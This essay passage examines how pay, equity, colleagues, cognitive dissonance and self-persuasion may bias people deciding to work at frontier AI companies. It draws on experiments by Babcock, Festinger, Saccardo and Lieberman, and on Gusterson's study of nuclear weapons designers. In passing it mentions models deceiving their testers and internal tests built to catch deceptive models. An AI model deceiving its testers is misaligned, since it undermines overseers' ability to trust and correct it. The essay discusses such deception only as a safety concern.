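### A motorcycle accident and a strike

Economists can detect this kind of bias by giving people the same evidence and randomly assigning them different interests. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each participant played one of the two sides, said what settlement would be fair, and predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for coming close. Then each pair tried to settle, knowing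 that delay would cost both money.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did, by about $18,500 when they knew their side first and about $7,000 when they didn't. Of the pairs who knew their sides first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the rest. The bonus for accuracy evidently did not stop people from reading the testimony in their own side's favor.

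The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when participants knew their role before they read the case, but the difference was substantially smaller than in the original experiment.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied a simulated wage dispute in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides disagreed more about what was fair. Giving the negotiators more background information made their judgments more self-serving. The same could happen to someone who reads more about AI strategy to decide whether to work at an AI company, because essays on the subject also contain material that supports either choice.

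### Advisers who learn their commission first

An experiment on financial advice comes closer to a career choice, because participants had to decide what was best for someone else while being paid to reach one answer. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and offered them a commission on one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others after they had privately done so. Those who learned of it first gave more biased advice. Greed alone should have biased both groups equally, since the commission was the same. The order mattered because an adviser who has already judged an investment to be worse finds it harder to tell herself that it is better.

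Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, extended the idea to 9,323 advisers. In their version, product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40% chance. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from B and learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission.

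Suppose the commission is on B and the draw pays nothing. The chance that B is the good version falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%.

B is then worth $1.00 to the client on average, and A is worth $1.20. An adviser who recommends B earns a 15-cent commission and costs the client 20 cents on average. But if she ignores the draw, both products seem to be worth $1.20 and taking the commission looks harmless. She can feel honest by giving this one piece of evidence too little weight, without inventing anything in B's favour. Advisers seemed to do this, since their stated beliefs about B stayed closer to 50% when the draw went against their interest than when it agreed with it.

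When advisers could choose whether to see their commission or the evidence first, 55% of a general online sample chose the commission, as did 45% of a sample who said they worked in finance or law. When their preferred order cost money, 41% were willing to pay to see the commission first, which makes bias easier, and 30% were willing to pay to see the evidence first, which protects against it.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then granted advisers' wishes at random, three-quarters of the time. Among advisers who got the order they wanted and had a conflict of interest, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended the product that earned them a commission 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked to see the evidence first. Among advisers who didn't get their wish, the gap disappeared. The order itself therefore affected recommendations, and the gap can't be explained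 only by more selfish advisers choosing to see the commission first.

### What carries over to a job offer

Candidates for frontier jobs are nearly always like advisers who learn their commission before they assess a product. They know roughly what the job pays and how their friends would react to their taking it before they work out whether the company is good for the world. Their evidence is also far more ambiguous than a draw from a known product, which should leave more room for bias.

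Someone who studied AI risk before anyone offered her a job is less exposed to motivated reasoning. Carlsmith writes that he feels lucky to have formed and published many of his core views about AI before joining a company. This somewhat protects his estimate of the danger, which he made years earlier. It offers less protection for his judgment that Anthropic was a good place for him to work, because that question became pressing only when he could go there.

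The size of the effects does not carry over to a job candidate's decision. An adviser risks 15 cents and spends a few minutes deciding about a stranger's money, while a candidate may spend months on the decision and ask people who disagree with her. She may care much more about getting it right, but she also has much more to gain from getting it wrong, and no experiment shows which difference matters more. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the gains from distorting beliefs, demand for seeing the commission first did not rise much further, so a bias seen at 15 cents is not necessarily enormous at $500,000.

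These experiments also do not show which participants were biased. The economists could detect the distortion because they compared whole groups and, in the advice experiment, knew the right answer. A researcher choosing a job cannot compare her judgment with the one she would have reached had she read the same essays without an offer.

### Pay, shares and the fear of missing out

A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000 a year in late 2025. In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Early and recent staff receive very different amounts, and employees can't always sell their shares when they want. Still, many candidates are choosing between a comfortable life at a university or non-profit and never having to worry about money again.

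Equity, meaning shares or options in the employer, creates a different motive from salary because its value depends on the company's success. It is also a kind of insurance for people who fear the "permanent underclass" that Jasmine Sun heard about, since shares in an AI company would be worth most if AI made their labour nearly worthless. Expecting AI to become more powerful can therefore strengthen someone's wish to join an AI company, even though it is also likely to make her think the technology is more dangerous.

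The best-known private evidence about money as a motive comes from the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. Elon Musk's lawyers obtained it in *Musk v. OpenAI*, his lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, and entries became public in January 2026. In autumn 2017, when the founders were arguing with Musk about a for-profit arm and who would control it, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another entry he wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk.

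Musk chose these lines from Brockman's diary because they helped his case, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts and accusing him of quoting them out of context. People use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject. Brockman had also worked at OpenAI for almost two years when he wrote the entries, so they provide little evidence of why he helped to start it. But they show that he had the prospect of great personal wealth in mind while thinking about what form OpenAI should take.

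What he wrote doesn't show that his wish biased his reasoning. In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people don't notice how their wishes affect their thinking. This man wrote down his wish and his moral doubts next to each other, so he had at least noticed both, though he could still have weighed them badly.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking any equity. In his new role he might have to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe, and he would then stand to lose a great deal of money. The reader thought that staff with influence over such decisions should ideally hold no AI investments.

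Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and saw two problems. Shares might distort his beliefs about the risk. Even if they didn't, they might make it costly for him to act on those beliefs, for instance if he thought Anthropic should drop out of the race. He thought refusing the equity would help a lot with both problems, although people who depend on a cash salary can also be afraid of making trouble.

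He nevertheless decided to accept it for now. He wanted to be able to donate, but he also mentioned freedom, security, helping his family and perhaps having children, and he was unusually candid about giving weight to motives that weren't altruistic. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. This plan means he will decide whether the shares are affecting his judgment while he has a claim to them.

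Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of his equity to charity, said that the value of his shares hardly ever crossed his mind when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought his surroundings were a far more serious problem, and listed his social circle, a stable and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being among those in the know. In his view, deciding to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily affect a person's outlook on these questions ten times as much as holding equity.

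One reply was that not noticing an influence is poor evidence of its absence, as Kunda's account also implies. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. But his comparison may well be right. Shares always affect a person's interests but only occasionally affect her thinking, while she hears her colleagues' arguments every day. A commenter accepted the comparison but drew the opposite practical conclusion, that such people should refuse the equity and also plan how to deal with their friends' influence.

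Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. According to the discussion, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity. Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares pledges half, and the match is also in shares. Her charities will receive $20 million and she will keep $5 million. If the company then loses half its value, she loses $2.5 million and her charities lose $10 million. She can therefore have more money depending on Anthropic's success than an employee with the same shares who donates nothing, and she can correctly tell herself that it isn't for her own benefit. The pledging employee said that his colleagues would give much larger sums than he would to causes he supports, so he would have nearly as strong an altruistic reason to want commercial success even without his own shares.

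Another commenter in the thread thought that if shares could sway a man's judgment, he was probably the wrong man for the job. The original reader replied that even honourable people rationalise when a situation is ambiguous, and that it would rarely be obvious in any one case that humanity's survival was at stake. The original reader's position is stronger, given how ordinary people responded when they read about a motorcycle accident.

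### Discovery, status and being there

Some people are motivated more by the work than by the money. In 2015 the *New Yorker* writer Raffi Khatchadourian watched Nick Bostrom ask Geoffrey Hinton why he continued his research if he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Most people are uncomfortable saying that they are risking other people's lives because a problem is interesting, so they have a strong reason to look for a better argument. The race argument is readily available, and it lets them see the interesting work as a duty.

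In remarks from June 2025 quoted in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Elon Musk said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He then realised that it was happening with or without him, and he preferred to be a participant rather than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

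The belief that AI is coming anyway doesn't explain this choice, because people who stay out of AI development can believe it too. Musk also expresses a preference for taking part. He does so openly, so his statement isn't evidence of self-deception, but it shows how easily someone less frank could say only that AI is inevitable and leave out that he would hate to miss it. Musk made the statement two years after founding xAI, when he already had a decision to defend.

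### What Bengio says he avoided

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, has given the clearest first-person account of motivated reasoning. Since 2023 he has said in talks and on his blog that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years and had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), but had not taken the arguments seriously enough. He thought machines with human-level abilities were a long way off. He has also said that he wanted to feel good about his work and looked the other way. He could no longer do that once he had seen ChatGPT and thought about what might happen to his children and grandchild.

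Bengio was a professor in Montreal, so if he is right about himself, avoidance can happen without a frontier company's salary. A scientist who has spent decades on something wants that work to be good for people. His case is closer to the experiments on unequal standards than to outright denial, since he read the arguments but gave them too little weight.

But Bengio gave this account after he changed his mind, and people who change their minds often need to explain why they were wrong. Progress in AI could also explain many of the same facts. In 2019 the best language models could barely keep a story consistent, and by early 2023 they could pass professional exams, so an impartial scientist might also have become much more worried. Bengio knows his own mind better than his readers do, but if his reasoning was motivated, he couldn't see the bias directly at the time and has to infer it now.

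### Whether incentives are enough

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a cynical explanation that requires no self-deception, which is that engineers might as well get rich before they die. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they apply it to an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but expects her company, or Google, to destroy the world whether or not she works there. If she joins, she gets a salary of six or seven figures, respectful attention from important people, and perhaps a share of power if everyone survives. Individual incentives like these push the group towards an outcome that kills them all.

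A hypothetical example shows why fear for her own life wouldn't stop a researcher from taking a job at an AI company. Suppose her work raises the risk of extinction by one in a million and she values her life at $10 million. The extra danger to her is then worth $10, far less than a day's pay. But across 8.1 billion people, the same added risk means 8,100 expected deaths. A completely selfish person could understand all of this and take the job, but someone with a conscience would have to believe that her work didn't increase the risk, and motivated reasoning would help her believe it.

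Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this account explains most of what happens at the companies, but they note that some people there do say the race is inevitable and they might as well enjoy it. They think it matters more that engineers have often convinced themselves their own inventions were safe, and that the founders of a new company usually overestimate its chances. They also suspect that many who talk about extinction have never really imagined it. These are guesses by two committed opponents of the companies, though they spoke to many of the founders before the companies existed.

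Yudkowsky and Soares's most useful suggestion is that whole professions can get used to a level of risk. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years, while Amodei has spoken calmly of a 10 to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with anaesthesia, where for more than two decades after the 1950s patients died at over a hundred times today's rate. Anaesthetists had plenty of studies of the problem, but they seem to have compared their record with the dangers of surgery, which made it look good. This could happen without anyone wanting to believe the risk was low. In the same way, a candidate whose future colleagues put the chance of doom at 30% may sincerely think her own estimate of 10% is optimistic.

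## Justifying the decision afterwards

Some people take a job at a frontier company without working out whether it will make the world safer. They may just like the work, or want to join their friends. After they start, relatives and former colleagues will ask how they justify the work, and they will want an answer. Post hoc justification means finding or strengthening reasons for a choice after making it. Those reasons may still be good. For example, an engineer who joined OpenAI for the salary may find a year later that she is persuading her team to delay unsafe releases.

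Dated documents sometimes show whether a justification came before the decision. Altman put the race argument to Musk about half a year before they launched OpenAI, so he did not invent it later to excuse the company, though motivated reasoning could already have influenced it. Amodei published his fullest account of the Race to the Top about five years after he co-founded Anthropic, but he may have believed it from the start. Most employees leave no record of what they thought before they accepted their offers, and they may not remember it accurately. *AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020) repeats a well-known claim from moral psychology that people usually judge by intuition and then reason to justify their first reaction. If so, an employee may sincerely remember deliberating before the decision when most of the deliberation came afterwards.

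### How a conflict could change a belief

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort a person feels when her actions conflict with her beliefs. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that this discomfort pushes people to change one or the other. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of a man who eats meat against his values and might feel better if he convinced himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals.

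An AI researcher could follow the same steps. She believes advanced AI might kill everyone, which conflicts with her knowledge that she spends her days making it more capable. Anything that explains her behaviour, such as pressure from others or a good cause, makes the conflict easier to bear. Any remaining discomfort motivates her to change something, but she can't undo the work she has already done.

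Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave a rough formula for the strength of dissonance. (This is James Carlsmith, not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.) If D stands for all the thoughts that conflict with an action and C for all those that support it, dissonance depends on

D ÷ (D + C).

The researcher can end the conflict by giving up her job. She can also reduce it by lowering her estimate of the risk, which reduces D, or by raising her estimate of her own usefulness, which increases C. If D is 6 and C is 2, the ratio is 0.75. If she comes to think AI is much less dangerous and D falls to 2, the ratio falls to 0.5. It also falls to 0.5 if she thinks AI is as dangerous as before but decides that her presence at the company is valuable, so that C rises to 6.

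Nobody can weigh thoughts in this way, but the example shows why a high p(doom) doesn't prove that someone has avoided rationalising. She may have kept her estimate of the danger and changed her opinion of her job instead. If staff mostly dealt with dissonance by lowering their risk estimates, long-serving employees should be among the least worried. Samuel Marks has said that senior people at Anthropic are generally more worried, which suggests that staff don't mostly do this, though senior people may be more worried because they know more.

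### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the theory on male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half an hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was unavailable and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. In 1959, $20 was worth more than $200 is today.

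An interviewer later asked the students to rate how enjoyable they had found the tasks, from −5 to +5. Students in a control group, who had not told anyone that the tasks were fun, averaged −0.45. Those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith explained that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, while students who had lied for $1 could reduce their discomfort by deciding that what they had said was mostly true.

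The students could also reduce their dissonance by deciding that the experiment was important to science, much as an AI employee might decide that her work is important to safety. The $1 group rated the experiment's scientific value higher than the $20 group did, but the evidence for this difference was fairly weak (p = 0.08), and it was weaker still for the difference between the $1 group and the control group.

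The experimenters discarded the data of 11 students, which left only 20 in each group. Some of the 11 had become suspicious, but four in the $1 group and two in the $20 group had refused the money, told the woman the truth or wanted to call her later to explain. People who resist lying are probably the least likely to talk themselves into believing the lie. If those four had stayed in the sample and each rated the tasks at −3, the $1 group's average would have been about 0.6 instead of 1.35.

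A higher salary gives someone more reason to judge a job favourably before she accepts it, but the theory implies that it should leave her with less need to justify the job afterwards, because the money already explains why she is there. Someone who took a large pay cut to join a safety team or a campaign against AI companies might therefore be under more pressure to believe in the work than a highly paid engineer. But this holds only if the engineer accepts money as an adequate reason. Hardly anyone would say that $550,000 a year justifies endangering humanity, so an engineer who believes she is doing that may need another reason, however much she earns.

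### What a much larger experiment found

Later researchers mostly stopped varying the reward and varied how free people felt to refuse. Someone who has no choice can blame whoever gave the order, so she should feel less dissonance than someone who chose freely. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was modelled on a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group.

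Two groups wrote arguments for a policy that most students opposed, usually an increase in tuition fees. Experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. All ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 9.

| What participants wrote | Reminded that they could refuse | How free they felt to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change in support |
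|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the unpopular policy | Yes | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the unpopular policy | No | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics | Yes | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made people feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Writing in favour of the policy moved opinions about half a point towards it, but the average was still 2.6 out of 9, which is firm opposition.

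Dissonance could explain this without choice playing any special role. People who argued against their own opinion reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But among those who freely wrote in favor of the unpopular policy, the most uncomfortable tended to support it least afterwards, which fits poorly with the idea that people change their opinions to relieve discomfort. Participants may instead have found some of their own arguments persuasive, a possibility Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out.

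Defenders of the theory objected that even the group without a reminder felt moderately free, so its members may have experienced dissonance too. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen et al., 2024) replies that in nine earlier studies, the participants who were supposed to feel unfree had felt even freer, yet researchers counted the results as support for the theory. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer et al., 2024) reanalysed the replication data and found that, as the theory predicts, people who argued for the unpopular policy moved towards it only if they reported feeling free to refuse. But nobody assigned those feelings at random, and Sleegers and colleagues note that students with strong opinions may both have felt less free and been harder to persuade.

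The older evidence cannot settle the dispute either. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 earlier studies of this kind, which averaged about 17 people per group. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology requires 86 people per group, and none of the studies had that many. None had registered its plan in advance, so experimenters could more easily have chosen the analysis that favoured the theory, and they may not have submitted failed studies to journals. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance. They tested one experimental method, which differed from the one used in the $1 and $20 experiment.

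*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint responding to this dispute, looks for the effect outside the laboratory. It concludes that conscripts do not come to justify their service in the predicted way, that hazing does not make fraternities more united, and that cults tend not to survive failed prophecies. Conscription is a poor test because conscripts can explain their service by the state's order, which should prevent dissonance. The fraternity evidence is more relevant to AI companies because students who endure hazing have chosen to join.

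Vaidis and colleagues failed to confirm the theory's claim that free choice strengthens self-justification. If it does, AI staff should be very prone to self-justification, because they choose their jobs. The results better support the more modest claim that people who argue for a position tend to move slightly towards it.

### When a choice only reveals a preference

Another group of experiments more closely resembles choosing between two job offers. In the free-choice design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. For about fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that people justify their choices.

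Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the same pattern can appear even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose someone rates two mugs at 6 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise, and each mug is equally likely to be worth 5 or 7 to her. She picks the one she likes more, or either if she likes them equally, so on average the mug she picks is worth 6.5 to her and the other is worth 5.5. If she later rates both accurately, an average gap of one point will appear because her choice reflected a preference that her first ratings missed, even though she likes each mug as much as before.

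Later researchers have mostly defended the effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argued that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though they could prove a version of it. They also pointed out that the gap appears when people choose blindly, which can't reveal the option they prefer. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

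Chen and Risen's warning is still useful for judging individual cases. A researcher may tell her friends that Anthropic and a government testing body would be equally good places to work, choose Anthropic, and speak of it much more warmly a year later. She may have persuaded herself that it was the better choice, but she may also have slightly preferred it all along. Unlike someone who takes home a mug, she will have learned a great deal about her choice. A survey of staff before and after they joined could not tell these explanations apart unless it also followed similar people who didn't join.

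The experiments also suggest that people think less of whatever they turn down. Someone who has resigned from OpenAI, or gave up a fortune by refusing a job there, has a motive to believe that the company is reckless. This motive may distort their view of the risk, just as choosing to work there may.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

The best way to test whether arguing for a position changes beliefs is to assign the position at random, as debating competitions already do. In *Self-Persuasion*, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions who had to argue for or against topical proposals. Because of the random assignment, a difference in beliefs between the two sides could not come from the opinions debaters brought with them.

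The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards whatever helped their side, and they became more confident that their side was right. The two sides' beliefs still differed after they heard each other's arguments in a debate of about an hour. Paying debaters ten times more for accurate answers did not remove the effect. But the effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, which may mean that practice in arguing both sides offers some protection.

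An AI company also gives its staff a side to argue. Employees recruit candidates, brief officials and defend the company online, and many defend their job to their parents. An employee may make the same case for years, much longer than the afternoon a debater spends on a motion. The effect could grow with repetition, but a one-day experiment can't show whether it does.

Self-persuasion doesn't always favour the employer. A safety researcher whose job is to convince colleagues that a model is dangerous spends her time finding arguments for that conclusion, and may end up more worried than the evidence justifies. People who publish objections to their employer as well as a defence of it, as Joe Carlsmith did, practise arguing both sides, unlike those who only defend the company.

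### Bandura's forms of moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for how people keep their moral standards but think about their conduct in a way that stops those standards from applying to it. This lets them live with a conflict without giving up any belief. An engineer might still believe that AI could kill everyone and that endangering others is wrong, yet rarely connect either belief with the model she is training. Hagendorff applies the idea to people who develop AI, but he argues from general psychology and does not measure how often they disengage in this way.

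Bandura's list of forms of moral disengagement includes dehumanising victims and blaming them for their own suffering. These two are less tempting when the harm is extinction, because the potential victims include the engineer and her family. The other forms closely resemble things people say about AI work. Each of those statements could also be a sound reason, so hearing one does not show that the speaker is morally disengaging.

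Moral justification presents harmful conduct as a means to a worthy end. "Someone careful has to be at the frontier" and "AI will cure cancer" can both do this. But every argument that accepts a harm for a greater good has the same form, including a surgeon's reason for cutting someone open. The argument about careful developers is a good reason if the premises of the race argument are true. It starts to look more like moral disengagement if the speaker would repeat it whether or not those premises were true.

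Euphemism makes an activity sound better than it is. "I work on alignment" can describe research on controlling dangerous systems or training that mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. The phrase may still be accurate in the second case, since one method can do both, as Christiano's did. The term "p(doom)" can reduce everyone's death to a number people joke about, but it also lets them compare estimates, which they couldn't do if they only said how frightened they were. Harsher words aren't always more accurate, since a critic who calls a company's product an "extinction machine" assumes the point its staff dispute.

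Favourable comparison makes conduct look acceptable by setting it beside something worse. Staff at one company may say that they are at least more careful than their competitors. Hagendorff notes that people tend to rate their own organisation as more ethical than others. If the staff of five companies each believe theirs is the most careful, at least four of the groups are mistaken. The race argument does require a comparison with rivals, but that comparison is a much weaker defence for an engineer whose realistic alternative was to leave AI altogether.

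People displace responsibility when they treat their own actions as someone else's decision. An engineer might say that she only trains the model and management decides whether to release it, or an executive might say that setting limits is up to governments. Both can be right. An engineer who secretly sabotaged a release would be taking authority nobody gave her, and a company can't force its rivals to slow down on its own. But an executive can't fairly leave the matter to governments while lobbying them against strict rules, as Mikhail Samin accuses Anthropic of doing.

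Responsibility can also spread across so many people that nobody feels much of it. Hagendorff thinks AI is especially prone to this because complex systems make it hard to say who did something wrong. People usually say, "I'm one of thousands, and someone else would do it," and as in the experiments with mice, this can be true of everyone who says it. Employees could respond by acting together, for instance by agreeing that they will all refuse to continue if a test gives a certain result.

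Finally, a person can disregard the consequences of her work or avoid learning about them. Someone who says "I try not to think about extinction" may be doing this, as Bengio says he did. Or she may have noticed that thinking about it all day makes her miserable and no more useful. If she still reads a colleague's report that a model has deceived its testers, and changes her plans when the findings are bad enough, she isn't disregarding the consequences.

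## How working at an AI company changes beliefs

A job can change people's beliefs even if they never felt a need to justify taking it. A researcher who joins Google DeepMind without any doubts, for example, will still spend her days with people who know a great deal about AI and mostly think that building it is reasonable. After three years she may think so too. That may be because she learned something or because she got used to the idea, and she could easily mistake one for the other.

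### Learning and value drift

Value drift is a gradual change in what a person cares about that her earlier self would not have endorsed. Learning changes her beliefs through new evidence that would have changed her earlier self's mind too. For example, two engineers might join Anthropic thinking that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that nobody should accept such a risk. One learns from internal tests, which catch deceptive models more reliably than she expected, and lowers her estimate to 10%. The other still says 20% a few years later but is no longer much bothered by it, which is probably value drift.

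Some cases fall between learning and value drift. A third engineer's estimate might fall to 10% only because she has heard relaxed people discuss the subject at lunch for two years. She hasn't learned much, but she still cares about the same things, so this isn't value drift in the strict sense. Value drift isn't always bad, either. Someone who joined a company for the puzzles might come to care about the people her work could hurt, a concern she might once have found tiresome.

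Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, so one who changes her mind about AI risk has not necessarily been corrupted. Employees work with unreleased models, and they see what managers do when a safeguard would delay a launch. What they learn can also make them more worried. But an employee often can't tell her friends which fact changed her mind. If she says they would agree had they seen what she has seen, she may be right, but they can't check.

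### What surrounds an employee

Colleagues' opinions are evidence, and a reasonable person gives them weight, though it is easy to give them too much. Suppose a new employee thinks it equally likely that her company does more good than harm or the reverse, and that any colleague's opinion on this is right 60% of the time. Each colleague who approves of the company multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If five colleagues approve and each worked it out independently, the odds become

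1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1,

and she should be about 88% confident that the company does good. If all five took their opinion from the same essay by the chief executive, they count as roughly one person and she should stop at 60%. If everyone who disapproves stays away or soon leaves, she would hear five approvals whether or not the company did good, so she should stay at 50%. Hardly anyone does this sum about their friends.

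Confidentiality makes the problem worse by excluding the people most likely to disagree. An employee who is worried about an unreleased model can't describe it to her old supervisor or her husband. She can discuss it only with colleagues who also know about it and have so far decided to stay at the company.

Daily work also takes a researcher's attention away from the question that brought her to the company. She may have joined to find out whether anyone can control a superintelligence, but this week she has to find out why a training run keeps crashing. She can find the cause of the crash, and people thank her when she does. She never decides to drop the original question, but she stops working on it because nobody sets a deadline for answering it.

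Loyalty to colleagues can also change what an employee believes. After a few years, criticism of the company can feel like criticism of the people who did her work when she was ill. The Anthropic employee who worried more about the influence of his surroundings than that of his shares said one reason was his reluctance to hurt people's feelings. In an online discussion, a critic of the companies suggested that engineers can believe their employer adds to the risk of extinction and still go along with it, partly because all their colleagues seem to be carrying on as usual. If many of those colleagues privately have the same doubts, they reassure one another by appearing calm.

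### Foremen and union stewards

It is hard to tell whether a job changed people's beliefs or whether people who already held those beliefs were more likely to get it. To separate the two, Seymour Lieberman asked more than 2,300 workers at an American factory in the early 1950s about management and the union before anyone knew who would be promoted. Over the following year, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards, who represent other workers in disputes with management. He then questioned them again and compared them with similar workers who had kept their old jobs.

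The new foremen had moved towards management's point of view. *Organization Change* (Sengpiehl, 1961), a review of research on how organisations change their members, reports that foremen's attitudes changed more than stewards' did, and that the change among stewards was statistically inconclusive. Lieberman had expected this difference because a foreman's post was permanent and took him out of the union, while a steward served part-time, faced re-election and still worked alongside the people he represented.

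Lieberman returned to the company in 1954, after a recession had led it to cut the number of foremen. Eight of the 23 foremen and 14 of the 35 stewards were ordinary workers again. According to Sengpiehl, workers who returned to their former position lost the attitudes they had acquired on promotion.

The demoted foremen's turn against management is hard to explain if they had simply learned the truth about it, because a man who discovers from the inside that his managers are fair doesn't forget it when he goes back to the assembly line. But being demoted also gave them a new reason to dislike their managers. Their interests changed along with their companions, and the study can't separate the two influences. This part of the study is also very small, with only eight former foremen.

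If AI companies affect people in the same way, employees who leave should drift back towards the opinions they held before they joined. Resignations are a poor test of this. Someone like Jacob Coxon may sound more alarmed than his former colleagues after leaving, but he left because he was alarmed, whereas Lieberman's foremen had no choice about leaving their role. A round of layoffs at a frontier company would be a much better test, if someone had surveyed the staff beforehand.

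### The bomb designers at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied people who worked on nuclear weapons, which could also have killed a large part of humanity. He had campaigned in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons, then debated a weapons designer at a high school and was surprised to like him. In 1987, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he moved to Livermore, California, home of the laboratory that designed the neutron bomb. He shared houses with its employees, went to their churches and joined the singles' group. His 1996 book about them, *Nuclear Rites*, is based on interviews because he couldn't watch them design weapons, as Yee (1998) points out in a review also titled *Nuclear Rites*.

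Gusterson had expected nuclear weapons designers to be Reagan Republicans but found a mixture. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), an interview with him, mentions a designer who had escaped from North Korea and wanted to fight communism, and many liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. They shared a belief in deterrence, the theory that a country won't attack if it expects devastating retaliation. In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson said the designers were quite sure that nobody would ever use the weapons.

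One former Vietnam protester finished his studies when jobs for physicists were scarce. He decided that conventional weapons he designed would kill people, while nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. He seems to have reached this conclusion while choosing the job rather than after starting it, though working at the laboratory may have made it easier to keep. Gusterson mostly met his subjects after they had been hired and asked them to look back, so he is less able than Lieberman to tell whether the laboratory changed people or attracted those who already agreed. By 2002 he had recorded more than 100 such interviews, and he warned that memory is too complex and fragmented for them to count as objective (MIT News, *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*, 2002).

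Gusterson explains how the laboratory could have shaped its scientists. In an excerpt reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, an antinuclear organisation, he writes that secrecy set the scientists apart as a somewhat isolated elite, made them loyal to their group, and led them to watch their own behaviour. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book, says that scientists policed themselves to avoid suspect acts, such as attending peace activists' meetings. They couldn't discuss their work even with their spouses, and one wife learned what her husband's project was only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson.

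Nuclear tests were the last stage of a weapons designer's training. A designer could spend 18 months preparing for an explosion that was over almost at once, and in the last weeks he might work 80 hours a week and sleep in his office. He became close to his team. When the bomb exploded with the force he had predicted, Gusterson told Dreifus, he became convinced that he controlled it. That belief went far beyond the evidence. A successful test shows that a bomb works when its designers want it to, but not whether a future president will use it. Yet MIT Technology Review reports that the scientists extended their sense of mastery from the tests to world politics.

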